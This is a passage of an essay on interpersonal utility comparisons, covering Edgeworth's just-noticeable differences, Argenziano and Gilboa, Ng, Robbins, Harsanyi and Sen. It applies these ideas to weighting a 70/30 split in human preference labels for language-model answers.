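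Money works as a common unit if an extra dollar is always worth the same to everyone. If utility is the logarithm of a person's consumption, a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to everyone's utility, so the common unit is a percentage of consumption rather than a dollar. The choice of unit can change which option has the higher total. Suppose the seventy offer $1 each for A and the thirty offer $6 each for B. In dollars, B has the higher total, $180 to $70. But if utility is logarithmic in wealth and the thirty are more than 2.57 times as rich as the seventy, A has the higher total, because $6 is a small enough part of the thirty's wealth.

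Economists often convert well-being into money at fixed reference prices. Caradonna and Raines quote Paul Samuelson, who called adding up such figures a "perversion". In one example they give, two tax reforms raise equal revenue, but the sum of money values is higher under one reform and the sum of comparable utilities is higher under the other.

Caradonna and Raines's main result is that a planner who compares people in a common unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, has to be a utilitarian. But more than one unit may qualify, and different units generally lead to different totals. For preferences over gambles, they show that three well-known rules are utilitarian sums in different units: Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism, and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over a reference point. In the 70/30 population, adding the gaps of 1 and 6 directly selects B, while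 relative utilitarianism selects A. If the Nash rule can choose by lottery and measures gains from each person's worse answer, it gives A a 70% chance. Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum in which the 6 only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the best lottery. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among the units takes further economic or moral considerations, and they don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people actually feel.

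### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in the same unit, the smallest increase a person can notice. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure", he wrote, "of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Two later papers derive his proposal from axioms.

Both start from the fact that people can't detect very small differences. Someone may be unable to tell a cup of coffee from one with an extra grain of sugar, and fail again at each further grain, but can easily tell the first cup from the last. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, represent such a person with a utility function u and a threshold δ:

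the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ

Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as one that people judge correctly 75% of the time. The number of these steps between two options gives, up to rounding, a cardinal measure of how far apart they are.

Society also gets a threshold, δ₀, and Argenziano and Gilboa add one axiom, Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society prefers it exactly when that person does. Now raise one person's utility by slightly more than their δ. They notice, so society must prefer the change, and social welfare has to rise by more than δ₀. If their utility rises by exactly δ, they don't notice, and welfare may rise by no more than δ₀. With continuous functions, a full step for one person must therefore add exactly δ₀ to welfare, whoever the person is and however well off everybody else is. In whole steps, this gives

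social welfare = constant + δ₀ · Σ uᵢ/δᵢ

so each person's weight is the inverse of their threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa sum up the principle as "one person, one jnd", where jnd stands for just-noticeable difference.

Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had reached the same formula from a different axiom, that society should prefer a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Suppose that, in a society of two, Ana gains slightly more than one noticeable step and Ben loses slightly less than one. Ana prefers the change and Ben notices no difference, so society should prefer it. The same holds if they swap roles. At the boundary between these cases, society must be indifferent between a step for Ana and a step for Ben.

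Argenziano and Gilboa object that this axiom permits a kind of deception, because it lets society take a cent from someone who won't notice. Ng later replied that their own formula allows the same transfer. He also argues that the disagreement about weights is only apparent, because he measures each person's utility in noticeable steps from the start and so doesn't need to divide by δ.

Ng's criticism of Consistency matters more for language models. The axiom assumes that people care only about their own goods and that no public goods change. A chatbot answer that serves everybody is a public good, so changing it for one person changes it for everyone. Ng repairs the axiom by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods, but he acknowledges that choice data alone are then no longer enough.

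Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone picks the better answer 75% of the time when the gap is log 3, or 1.10. The difference between A and B is therefore 0.9 noticeable steps for the seventy and 5.5 for the thirty, and the average is −1.0 steps. Counting noticeable differences equally is the same as assuming equal noise. That gives the equal-noise assumption a moral argument, which developers rarely offer. (The theorem fixes the sum only in whole steps, and at the 75% threshold the seventy officially don't notice any difference. At a 70% threshold they do, and B still wins.)

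The argument is persuasive when the person who notices more also suffers more. Argenziano and Gilboa mention a disabled driver, who notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, and a starving person, for whom ten cents' worth of bread makes a noticeable difference. But they also give a case where the rule looks outrageous. A connoisseur and a layperson are to share an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur perceives many noticeable differences between the bottles and the layperson hardly any, so the connoisseur gets the better wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate wine by drinking it. Over a long enough period, educating the layperson might increase the total number of noticeable differences.

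That reply doesn't help when people discriminate more finely without caring more. Suppose the thirty are professional editors who detect small differences in wording, and the seventy are ordinary readers who would gain just as much from the answer they prefer. The editors choose six times as precisely, so the rule gives each of them six times the weight. A tired annotator notices less, so the rule gives them less weight. Edgeworth's wording is less open to this objection because he counted perceivable increments of pleasure, and a connoisseur may perceive ten differences in taste but hardly any difference in enjoyment. Comparison labels, however, record how well people tell answers apart and don't separately measure how much pleasure each difference brings.

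### Robbins and Harsanyi

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such disputes. In a 1938 paper he retold a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with this view but saw no scientific way to refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists recognised this as an ethical assumption. Caradonna and Raines describe a broad consensus since then that interpersonal comparisons need value judgements from outside economics.

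Harsanyi thought this too pessimistic. People compare utilities every day, for instance when they decide which of two friends would get more out of a spare ticket. They imagine themselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi conceded that this requires an assumption that observation can't prove, that people would react similarly if all these factors were the same. But he pointed out that believing other people have feelings at all rests on a similar assumption.

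His method uses evidence that comparison labels don't contain. To decide whether the thirty are sharp-eyed editors or people with a lot to lose, a developer can ask what happens to them if the system gives answer A. Most people can imagine the loss to a student who has to leave university without a grant, and they can judge without a noise curve that it outweighs a slightly longer answer. The method works less well for tastes and convictions the observer doesn't share. Two observers may also imagine the same person's position differently, and then they have no agreed way to decide who is right. Robbins would presumably call their disagreement ethical.

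### Comparing people roughly

Amartya Sen proposed a compromise in 1970 called partial comparability. Few people would hesitate to say that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained from watching it, even if nobody can state the exchange rate between his joy and their misery. Sen therefore allows a range of scales for each person, and ranks one option above another only if it has the larger sum for every combination of scales within those ranges.

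In the 70/30 population, keep the seventy's scale at 1 and multiply the thirty's utilities by k. The average difference is

0.7 − 1.8k

which changes sign at k = 0.39.

| Admissible values of k | Average difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | −0.2 to −2.9 | B |
| 1/3 to 3 | +0.1 to −4.7 | none |
| 1/6 to 1 | +0.4 to −1.1 | none |

The last row ranges from equal noise to a minority six times as precise as the majority. A developer who thinks anything in that range is possible can't choose between A and B on utilitarian grounds, but one who is confident that the minority's scale is at least half the majority's can choose B without knowing the exact ratio.

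Such a ranking may be useful even if it leaves gaps. If we add C, a clumsier version of B that everybody finds worse than B by 1, and let k range from 0.5 to 2, B beats both A and C at every scale. A and C remain unranked because the average difference between them, 1.4 − 1.5k, runs from +0.65 to −1.6. The developer can still pick B as the best answer without that comparison.

The verdict is much less secure if the seventy's scale is uncertain as well. If both groups' scales can be anywhere from half to twice the common unit, the average can be as high as 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 1.8 = +0.5, so B no longer wins at every combination of scales. B is the secure choice only if both groups' scales are within a factor of 1.6 of the common unit.
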